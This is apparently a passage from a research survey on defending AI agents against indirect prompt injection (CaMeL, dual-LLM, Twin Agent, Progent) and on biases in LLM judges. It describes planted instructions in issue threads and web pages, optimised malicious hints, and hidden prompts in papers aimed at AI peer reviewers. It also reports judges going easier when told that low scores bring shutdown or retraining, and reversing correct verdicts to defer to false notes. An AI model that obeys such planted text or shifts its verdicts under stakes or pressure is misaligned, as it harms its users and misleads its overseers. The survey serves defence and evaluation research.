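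*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark overwrite information that the user's task requires. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could finish the task. AgentDojo's completion rates under attack are therefore too low for every system.

AgentDojo counted two successful attacks against CaMeL. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's payment instructions. In the other, the agent had quoted some hotel reviews word for word, which triggered the automatic scoring. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems had trouble with the same few cases and concluded that these cases mark a "semantic limit" of information-flow control. That conclusion seems right for the payment case. A user who says "pay the bill in this file" has given the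 file authority over the payment, and a label can't show whether the bill is genuine.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Developers can apply the same principle in systems simpler than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to do so.

| Pattern | Rule | A version for the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can run the tests or assign the issue to a person |
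| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | It plans to read the thread, run the tests and draft a reply, and the thread can't add a step |
| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one item and answer in a narrow format | One model per comment reports whether the comment contains an error message |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads, and a model with tools sees only variables | The reading model stores the affected version number in a variable |
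| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The program passes the version number to a test script |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text from the context when the agent no longer needs it | The agent keeps the name of the failing test and drops the thread |

Each pattern gives up some flexibility. An action selector is very hard to hijack, but it can't fix a bug that requires new code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend designing agents for specific jobs.

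Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) is a simpler guideline. It says that, within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

If a task requires all three properties, Meta recommends human approval or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers actions such as deleting files. The rule still allows an agent to read untrusted text and change things if it can't access anything sensitive. An attacker could use such an agent to vandalise a public project, so the rule's protection depends heavily on what the developer counts as sensitive.

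A bug-fixing agent on a developer's computer usually has all three properties. Running it in an isolated environment with no credentials removes its access to sensitive systems, but somebody still has to review the patch it sends back to the project.

### When the next step depends on what was read

Strict separation works best when the user's request already determines what the agent should do. The agent in the Bob example fetches notes, finds a file and sends it, whatever the notes contain. But when debugging, an agent has to read the error message before it can know which file to open.

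If an agent's action is A = π(T, U, I), where U is the untrusted text, a strictly separated agent's action is A = π(T, ∅, I). Hu and colleagues tested this separation on their GitHub issues with planted instructions. The undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. A dual agent whose acting half received nothing from its reading half carried out no attacks, but it fixed no bugs because the acting half couldn't find out what they were.

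*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed plans also fail on less demanding work. In one example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address, so the call returns an error. A useful agent would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan repeats the failed call. A plan can include branches for some errors, but nobody can foresee every error, and an attacker who controls the service's response can choose which branch runs.

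They also criticise fixed policies, using the example of CaMeL's rule for money transfers on AgentDojo, which requires that the recipient come from the user. The rule blocks a legitimate request to pay a bill when the payee's details are in the attached invoice. It also doesn't check the source of the amount, so if a user asks to repay Joe for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, a planted web page can inflate the payment.

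How much this matters depends on the work. Xiang and colleagues say only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that about 20 of the 97 are "data dependent", meaning that no single sequence of calls works for every possible input. The second count is higher because it includes many tasks that a program can handle with a simple condition, such as creating a calendar entry only if there is a meeting request. By either count, fixed plans suit most of the benchmark, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a system would handle debugging.

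Researchers in 2026 have tried several ways of letting some untrusted information back into the agent's decisions.

#### Short hints

Twin Agent, from Hu and colleagues, allows a short message through. An Explore Agent reads the issue thread but can't run commands. A Safe Agent runs commands but can't read the thread. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint:

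H = π_e(T, U, I), with length(H) ≤ b

A = π_s(T, H, I)

Here π_e and π_s are the two agents and b is the limit, which was 100 characters for coding. Since both agents share the same history, the hint needs to contain only what the Safe Agent lacks for its next step. A detector also blocks hints that look like planted instructions.

Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as the undefended agent, and none of the standard attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 62.9% of tasks, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. In the Slack environment, however, task completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

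The design relies on the assumption that short injections rarely work on strong models. To test it, Hu and colleagues optimised 20 malicious hints and added text to the bug reports to make the Explore Agent forward them. The Explore Agent forwarded them every time when tested on its own. In full runs on 232 bugs, at least one malicious hint passed the detector in 57 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of the 232). No attack succeeded when the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, so the original successes look random. Allowing longer hints improved bug fixing but also helped the attacker.

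The attacks tried to make the Safe Agent write or delete a file. None tried to mislead it about the bug, though a 100-character hint is long enough to recommend the wrong package. The Safe Agent also reads the repository and the output of its own commands directly, so the hint limit gives no protection if an attacker can plant text there. Hu and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

#### Permission for each field

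Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, lets a value from untrusted text into an action if it goes in the right field. A log from an automated build is a reasonable source for the name of the file that failed. It shouldn't decide which tool to run or whether somebody has approved the change. With W for text that an attacker could write, D for a checked value and X for a field that affects what an action does, the rule is:

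W ↛ X unless W → D → X

A small piece of trusted code has to check the value and approve it for one field. For a file path, it might confirm that the path lies inside the project. The agent can then use the approved path as the file to edit, but not as the name of a package to install. The agent may also quote untrusted text in a comment, where it has no authority.

Some fields need further checks because a patch or a database command may look like data but changes what the system does. The software works out its exact effect and checks that instead. The action also needs separate permission, so that a log entry marking a payment as failed can't trigger a second payment on its own.

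In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro recorded 231 safe completions and no unauthorised action. Of the remaining episodes, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the software didn't authorise the effect, and 35 because the work was inadequate. The system also ran on AgentDojo, but the 199 safe completions in 720 episodes combine results from six test conditions, so they can't be compared directly with the results for CaMeL or FIDES.

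In one set of tests, the models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases, and a prompt explaining the policy reduced that to 67. The software blocked all of these proposals. But "unauthorised" here means contrary to the written policy, so the result doesn't show that the policies were right. An audit of the initial policies found 18 problems, half of them serious, including a policy that accepted approval in ordinary language. Santos-Grueiro corrected the problems and expects policies written by other people to need the same kind of review.

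#### Narrow questions for a model

Xiang and colleagues would let an agent revise both its plan and its policy as it works. Ordinary code can't always determine whether a revision serves the user's task, so they propose using a model for this. The model would receive a structured record of the task so far and the proposed change, such as replacing one service address with another. It would judge only whether the change is acceptable, without reading the web page or log that prompted it. They prefer ordinary rules wherever those are enough, and human judgement where the user's intention is unclear.

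This should make the model harder to manipulate, since an attacker has much less room to write in. But the record still contains some of the attacker's text, such as the new address or the name of a package. It may also leave out information that would show whether the change is safe. Xiang and colleagues' position paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often such a model would be wrong. They accept that their approach offers no complete guarantee, and aim instead to make attacks harder to carry out.

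The case for strict separation is strong when a task is repetitive and a mistake would do serious harm, as with routine payments to known recipients. Developers can write the plan and the policy once, and a guarantee is worth some lost flexibility. In open-ended debugging, the dual agent scored zero, so developers have little reason to choose it. They have to accept some influence from untrusted text and decide how narrowly to limit it.

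### Attackers who know the design

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that relied on prompts, training and filters. Narisetty and colleagues warn that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES owe their reputation mostly to tests against fixed attacks, as the earlier defences once did. In June 2026 they published a small adaptive test of another such design, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A model writes that list and can extend it during the task, so an attacker can target that model.

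Progent was tested on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, against an attack written to present the harmful action as a routine step the user had already approved. The whole test was repeated three times.

| Average over three AgentDojo environments | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

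The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, possibly because its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. The authors acknowledge that this makes it a weak test. They used a single handwritten attack and eight user tasks per environment, and in one environment no attack succeeded even without a defence. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

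*AutoDojo* (2026), also from June, generates new attacks instead of using a fixed list. It tested CaMeL and DRIFT, a related design that uses models to revise its plan and remove suspicious text. With either defense, both fixed and generated attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on almost every model. But the generated attacks weren't always stronger. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the fixed attacks.

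These results are encouraging, but an attacker can still look for harmful actions that the policy allows. Neither study searched for such actions nearly as hard as Nasr and colleagues tried to break filters.

Separation also deals with only one kind of threat. Keeping outside text away from an agent's tools can't help much if the agent is already working for the attacker. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested four defences, including the dual-LLM pattern, on groups of cooperating agents, against deliberate misuse by a user, a compromised agent and collusion between agents. None of the four worked against everything.

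### Costs and adoption

The figures below show the scale of each design's drawbacks, but they can't be used to rank the designs because researchers used different units and models.

| Design | Tasks completed without and with it | Other measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (o3) | 84% and 77% | 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens |
| FIDES (GPT-4o) | 84.3% and 50.0% | extra model calls, not measured |
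| Twin Agent (GPT-5.2, coding) | 61.2% and 62.5% | about twice the price per bug |
| Progent (Qwen2.5-7B, under attack) | 45.2% and 27.1% | about 15 times as many model calls |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity (hosted models, AgentDojo) | no direct comparison | 9 to 15 seconds per request |

Setting up these systems also takes work. CaMeL's planner needs the format of every tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add those formats to the tool descriptions in both of its benchmarks, and describes this as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools. Writing policies probably takes more effort. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and the code that checks values needed 141 tests.

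Progent is easier to add to an existing product than CaMeL because it can run as a separate layer between an unmodified agent and its tools, whereas developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES has a deployed version, but it treats unlabelled values as trusted. Treating them as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate actions.

Products have so far adopted parts of these designs more readily than whole systems. In December 2025, Google described a safeguard for Chrome's browsing agent in which a second model checks each proposed action without seeing the web page's content. Google said the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the safeguard. The main model still reads the page and proposes the actions, so only the check is isolated from the page's content.

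Coding agents are further from this separation. In the three that Choi and colleagues attacked, the same model read the issue thread and proposed the commands.

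## How the evaluator's own context changes its verdict

The model that checks actions in Chrome doesn't see the web page, but many evaluators receive much more than the item they judge. An LLM judge's prompt may explain the purpose of the evaluation, give an earlier draft's score, or include the discussion that led to an answer. In the formula v = J(r, x, z), this additional context is z. Researchers test whether it affects the verdict v by running the same judge J again with a different z but the same rubric r and item x.

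### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) used 1,520 fixed answers to prompts from three benchmarks in *Context Over Content*. HarmBench and WildGuard test how models handle harmful requests, while MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions. Some answers were safe and helpful, some were refusals, and some were openly harmful. The rest were borderline, such as an answer that accurately explained which household chemicals react dangerously but gave no safety advice.

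Three open-weight judges labelled each of 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four system prompts, giving 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. The others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

If an unsafe verdict counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, the *verdict shift* for a framing c, compared with the neutral prompt c₀, is

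ΔV(c) = (100 / N) × Σ [v_i(c) − v_i(c₀)]

where the sum runs over the N answers. A negative shift means that the judge called fewer answers unsafe.

The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the neutral prompt, it called 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers unsafe. With the message about deployment, it called 23.3% of them unsafe:

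ΔV = 23.3 − 33.1 = −9.8 percentage points

That is about 15 fewer unsafe verdicts among 150 answers, or a 30% drop in what the judge flagged.

Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment message to make judges stricter, since a harmful model would reach more people. They also expected the shutdown message to have the strongest effect, but it moved the same judge by only 2.3 points on the same answers. They speculate that training has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler explanation is that any extra paragraph marked as important would have moved the verdicts. The experiment had no control message of similar length that left out the stakes, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

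#### How general the leniency is

The 9.8-point shift overstates the typical effect because it is the largest of 72, one for each combination of judge, framing, type of answer and safety benchmark. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of the 72 shifts were zero or negative, and treat this as evidence of leniency. Their full results contain 56 such shifts, of which 46 were negative and 10 were zero. The other 16 were positive, meaning the judge became stricter.

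None of the ten zero shifts is evidence of leniency, and in six of them the rate could not have fallen because the judge had called no answers unsafe with the neutral prompt. Some of the negative shifts are only slightly better evidence. DeepSeek-V3 called one of the 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe with the neutral prompt and none with the other three prompts, and that refusal accounts for three of the 46 negative shifts.

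The two benchmarks also give quite different pictures.

| Benchmark | More lenient | No change | Stricter | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

The pattern on HarmBench is hard to attribute to chance. On WildGuard it nearly disappears, and one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, became stricter in five cases and more lenient in one. The paper gives average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each judge and framing across both benchmarks, but its detailed results average −0.3 to −2.6.

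On MT-Bench, which the count of 72 excludes, DeepSeek-V3 became up to 12.5 points more lenient towards flawed answers but up to 11.3 points stricter towards refusals. The DeepSeek-R1 results for MT-Bench cover only two of the four types of answer, with 9 to 13 answers in each condition instead of 80, although the paper reports that every judgment produced a usable verdict.

A shift toward leniency can be an improvement. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10.0% of the safe HarmBench answers unsafe with the neutral prompt, but only 7.3% with each of the other prompts. The openly harmful answers are a better measure of damage. The shutdown message lowered Qwen's detection rate on those answers from 96.0% to 92.0%, but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 86.7% to 89.3%.

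#### What the judge's reasoning contained

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for any mention of the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments, and concluded that people can't detect this bias by reading a judge's chain of thought.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The search covered one judge and used a list of keywords, so it would have missed a paraphrase. Finding zero matches is also suspicious, because the list included everyday words such as "production" and "consequence", which ought to appear by chance somewhere in thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and crime. The search may not have worked as intended, and the paper does not describe testing it on reasoning known to mention the framing.

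Adding a message about consequences can change a judge's verdicts on identical text, most clearly on borderline cases, but neither the size nor the direction of the change is reliable.

### Earlier scores and verdicts

A judge's context often contains someone else's opinion of the item being judged. For example, when software sends a rejected draft back for revision, the earlier score may stay in the prompt for the next round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score affects the next one. The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where it means that an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it.

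Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition than when they saw only the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's scores barely changed. The effect was weakest for code review, at 0.05 points on average.

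GPT-4.1 was 93% likely to give one piece of creative writing a 5 without an earlier score and almost certain to give it a 4 with one. It hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the drop seems to come more from the information that the text had already failed than from the number itself. On a summarising task, however, each extra point in the earlier score added about 0.27 to the new one.

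It was reasonable for the judges to use the earlier scores, because a real score is some evidence about a text and nobody had told them that these were random. But developers usually ask for a second verdict to catch errors in the first, so the first verdict's influence is a problem. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on 441 human-labelled items for a system that checks messaging campaigns against its rules. The system's original classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it judged the items afresh, but only 11.3% when it also saw the classifier's wrong label. On the other 219 items, seeing a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

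A warning to disregard the metadata removed the loss of accuracy on those 219 items. The warning didn't help on the summarising task, and asking the judge to reason step by step there made the effect larger. A developer would therefore have to test such a warning on the task it is meant for.

#### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge with tools should be harder to sway, because it can run the tests or query the database instead of taking someone's word. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four such judges the finished work of other agents. They recorded each judge's own verdict, then ran the judge again with a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

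The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right. It led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one example, the judge confirmed both with and without the note that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, but with the note it failed the agent.

Brown and colleagues used three models to classify how the judges went wrong, and one of the three was also a judge being tested. In between 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in the database example. The two open-weight judges more often stopped looking too soon or made up evidence. Reading the judge's reasoning would expose many of the Claude cases, which is more encouraging than the result of the keyword search on DeepSeek-R1.

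A note saying that the work had a fault affected the judge's verdict far more than one asking the judge to check for it. A note that named an expert but made no claim had no more effect than a meaningless sentence of the same length, so extra text alone doesn't explain these results. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

The note had roughly half as much effect in the middle of the agent's transcript as in the judge's instructions. A stranger's claim in an issue thread would probably affect the verdict less than a developer's note would, but still have some effect.

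On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. So a judge's context can make it too harsh as easily as too lenient, and a developer who checks only for leniency will miss the verdicts that are too harsh.

The Claude judges also reversed more verdicts in runs where they investigated longer. Difficult cases probably take longer and are easier to overturn, so we can't conclude from this that investigating is harmful.

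### Other agents' views

When several agents discuss a problem before one of them answers, the judge may see the discussion as well as the answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge. A model answered a question in one to three sentences, read the views of six named people, and answered again. The six views were all correct, all incorrect or evenly split. Judges then rated the new answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six views ("blind") and once with them ("informed").

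The six people's views affected the answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, a classifier put the average probability that an answer supported a particular false claim at 14.2% without the views and 32.6% when all six people endorsed the claim.

To measure the effect on the judges, Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a higher value of μ makes a higher rating more likely:

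μ = α(θ − β) + γd

Here θ is the quality of the answer, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and β is how severe the judge is. For an informed rating, d is +1 if the six views were right, −1 if they were wrong and 0 if they were split. The last term drops out for a blind rating. A judge with a positive γ rates the same answer higher when it sees six correct views and lower when it sees six wrong ones; a negative γ reverses this.

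| Judge | γ on TruthfulQA | Change in the odds of a higher rating after six correct views |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | +89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | −1% |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | −9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | −16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 | −21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 | −28% |

The third column is e^γ − 1, which follows from the form of the model. The estimates for the two GPT judges came from separate fits, so their effect sizes aren't strictly comparable with the others.

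One judge moved one way, four moved the other way, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly moved, although it had clearly positive values of 0.26 and 0.46 on two other benchmarks. Averaging over the judges would hide most of this variation, and a developer who picked a single judge could get either result. The directions stayed the same when Guerra and colleagues removed every rating in which the judge and the answering model came from the same family, so self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own kind of output, doesn't explain them.

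γ is harder to interpret. The formula assumes that correct and wrong views have equal and opposite effects and that split views have none, so a judge that became harsher whenever it saw any discussion could still have a γ of zero. The formula also doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the six people, so a negative γ might mean that the judge reacted against the crowd or rewarded answers for agreeing with a crowd that was wrong. These problems don't undermine the finding that visible discussion changes the ratings of identical answers, in ways that differ between judges.

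#### The parallel with clinical trials

Guerra and colleagues compare a blind judge to a blinded assessor in a clinical trial, who doesn't know which patients received the treatment. An assessor who expects a drug to work may see an improvement that isn't there, which would inflate the drug's measured effect.

In their experiment, the six views are the treatment, the answer is the patient and the judge is the assessor. If x₀ is the first answer, x₁ the revised one and z the six views, the total change in rating has two parts:

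J(x₁, z) − J(x₀) = [J(x₁) − J(x₀)] + [J(x₁, z) − J(x₁)]

The first bracket is the change in the answer, and the second is the judge's reaction to the discussion. Suppose a judge rates the first answer 4, and rates the revised answer 2 when blind and 3 when informed. The answer got worse by two points, but someone who saw only the informed rating would think it got worse by one.

The parallel has limits. An assessor who doesn't know the treatment can still examine the whole patient, but a judge who can't see the discussion may not understand what an answer refers to. Blinding also can't remove an influence that is part of the item being judged. If the revised answer quotes the six people, the judge will read their views even if its prompt leaves out the discussion.

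### Papers that address their reviewers

Some peer reviewers now use language models to evaluate conference submissions, and some authors have put instructions in their papers to influence the verdict. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers containing instructions meant for an AI reviewer. In ten papers the instructions were to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The instructions in the other three set out in detail what the review should contain. According to a press report that Schneier quotes in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025), authors hid such instructions from human readers with white text or tiny type.

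The list is evidence of attempts, but not of their success. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, reports that hidden instructions can change AI reviews in controlled studies. Some models remain highly vulnerable, while others are much more resistant.

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, called the practice scientific misconduct in a July 2025 statement that Willison reproduced. ICML barred its reviewers from using language models, so in theory the instructions could not affect reviews. It did not accept this as an excuse, and compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* rules let organisers reject violators' papers and share their names with other conferences.

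The same statement accepted hidden prompts that detect the use of language models, and conference organisers soon adopted them. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a researcher named Shah led an effort to put hidden prompts into every paper submitted to ICML in 2026 to catch reviewers who used a language model after agreeing not to.

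ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers detected 506 reviewers who had broken the conference's rule on LLM use, 51 of whom had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Many authors have to review in exchange for submitting, and ICML rejected 497 papers because the reviewer attached to the submission had broken the rule. ICML says that a person checked every flagged review and that it was not judging the reviews' quality.

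NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also planted prompts, and some reviewers noticed them. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. When reviewers asked about the prompts, the organisers had to tell them not to hold these against the papers' authors. Atito called the method a "poor mechanism", while Shah defended it as "viable and feasible".

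The ICML trap caught 506 people, but it works only if the reviewer gives the model the original file and the model follows the hidden text. A more careful reviewer would avoid detection, so 506 is a minimum. The trap also depends on the same weakness that the dishonest authors were exploiting, which developers are trying to train away.

### Why judgment is harder to protect than commands

A judge that ignored every instruction in a paper could still be influenced by the rest of its text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. In another, AI-written papers with no real experiments behind them received favourable reviews.

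The judgment integrity condition proposed by Qu and colleagues covers this kind of influence because it requires a decision to stay the same after any addition δ that doesn't change the correct answer. They contrast it with "instruction integrity", which requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user.

Software can enforce instruction integrity by keeping outside text from influencing the choice of action, as CaMeL does by writing its program before reading any outside text. Ordinary code can also check a tool call's name and arguments. Neither method protects a review score, because the score is supposed to depend on the paper. Labeling data as trusted or untrusted doesn't help much either, since any score based on an untrusted paper is itself untrusted, even if the paper contains no attempt to manipulate the judge.

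Qu and colleagues examined eleven defence systems and found none that fully enforced judgment integrity. Five offered partial protection, mostly by filtering out suspicious text. The researchers rated CaMeL as giving full protection for instructions and data flow, but none for judgment.

The condition is also hard to test, because someone has to decide which additions are irrelevant. A clearer rewrite of a paper should raise its score only if the rubric covers clarity as well as scientific merit. Genuine praise from leading experts might be evidence. And the condition has to hold for every possible δ, while a test can try only a sample.

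A judge can pass the test and still be bad at judging. For example, a reviewer that gives every paper a 6 passes because irrelevant text never changes its score. Developers therefore also need to measure whether a judge can tell good work from bad.

### When more context helps a judge

Some context makes a judge much better. To check their rating scale, Guerra and colleagues had four small open-weight judges rate answers that the benchmarks listed as correct or wrong, both with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

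| | Without the correct answer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Mean rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the means | 1.59 | 3.30 |

The fall in the ratings of wrong answers is better evidence that the reference helped than the rise to 97.5% is. The correct answer being rated was identical to the one in the prompt, so the judge only had to notice the match. The left-hand column is worrying because these judges, relying on their own knowledge, failed to give a high rating to more than a quarter of the correct answers.

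A reference answer is unusually safe context because it comes from someone with no interest in the verdict, and the judge can compare the item with it directly. An earlier reviewer's opinion is less clearly safe. Brown and colleagues showed the judge notes that always contradicted its earlier verdict, so the notes were true whenever the judge had been wrong. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts but also reversed 18% of its correct ones. About a third of the corrections came from a better investigation, and the rest seem to have been luck or deference.

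The researchers then added one line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts. Harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5%, but helpful ones fell from 30% to 12%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the judge is right when it disagrees with a note. If that share is a, the judge's final accuracy in those disagreements is

with the note: 0.82a + 0.30(1 − a)

with the note and the warning: 0.95a + 0.12(1 − a)

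| Judge right in disagreements | Accuracy without the note | With the note | With the note and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| 65% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 78.4% |

On these figures, a judge should read the notes freely if it is right in less than about 58% of disagreements, read them with the warning if it is right in 58% to 71%, and not see them at all above that. The exact thresholds apply only to this judge and these tasks, and the warning may work less well elsewhere because the researchers wrote it knowing what the notes would look like. But the table shows why no single rule about context suits every judge, since other people's opinions help a weak judge and mostly hurt a strong one.

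The calculation also assumes that the note's author makes only honest mistakes. Someone who benefits from the verdict can write false notes only in the cases that matter most to them, and their good record on other cases would make the judge more likely to believe the false notes.

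## Preferences and errors that evaluators share with the systems they judge

LLM judges have preferences unrelated to quality, and they often make the same mistakes as the systems they judge. These preferences and mistakes can distort verdicts even when nobody has tried to influence the judge and its prompt contains only the rubric and the answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had 13 models grade the answers of nine others. Even the best judges' scores differed from human scores by up to five points, and judges tended to be lenient.

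A judge can agree with people on most answers and still get a system's overall pass rate wrong. Suppose it agrees with them on 90% of answers. If half its mistakes are lenient and half are harsh, the pass rate will be about right, but if they are all lenient, it will be ten points too high.

### Position, length and authority

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers test for it by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues reported this bias in 2023, along with biases towards longer answers and towards the judge's own answers.

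Position bias can still be very large. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight judges from four model families on 4,656 comparisons. In 55.4% of them, the judge picked a different winner when the order of the answers changed. For Gemma 2, the figure was 78.8%. All four judges date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Random error can't explain these rates. If a judge picks the better answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The judges also chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, which implies that nearly all the reversals favoured whichever answer came first.

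Length bias is a preference for longer answers whether or not the extra text is useful. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found this bias in three of the four judge models it compared, but not in Skywork.

Authority bias means giving a claim extra weight because of who supposedly made it. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier work in which even reasoning models showed this bias. But Brown and colleagues' test of expert notes suggests that a title matters less than the claim attached to it.

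### Telling self-preference from good judgment

A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may be biased, or it may write better answers. Self-preference is the part of this tendency that quality doesn't justify, so measuring it requires independent evidence of quality.

For maths and coding problems, researchers can measure self-preference by checking answers against the correct answer or a test suite and counting how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. For essays and summaries, they often use the majority verdict of other models that didn't write the answers, although those models have biases too. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses comparisons across several reference models instead of such labels. It found that some leading models recognised quality well but still strongly favoured their own answers.

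#### A control for confused judges

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even a perfect answer key isn't enough. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds the question hard, so it may vote for wrong answers no matter who wrote them. They therefore compare the judge's vote for its own wrong answer with its vote for another model's wrong answer to the same question:

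Δ = s(own wrong answer, right answer) − s(other model's wrong answer, right answer)

When judging pairs of answers to a set of competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 34.1% of the time, so only the 20-point difference could be self-preference. On news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries, 49.2% of the time compared with 67.0%.

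Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeds this control. That figure understates the problem for some judges, because a judge biased against its own answers can cancel out one biased towards them. In the maths test, seven of the 11 judges had a negative Δ, and Qwen2.5-72B's 20 points came from only 20 problems. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, three of the larger judges still favoured their own wrong answers by 17 to 23 points. About half of all tests still showed statistically significant self-preference.

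#### The same answer, different judges

Awuni and colleagues looked for a related bias, in which a judge favours other models from its own family. No model judged its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
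| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

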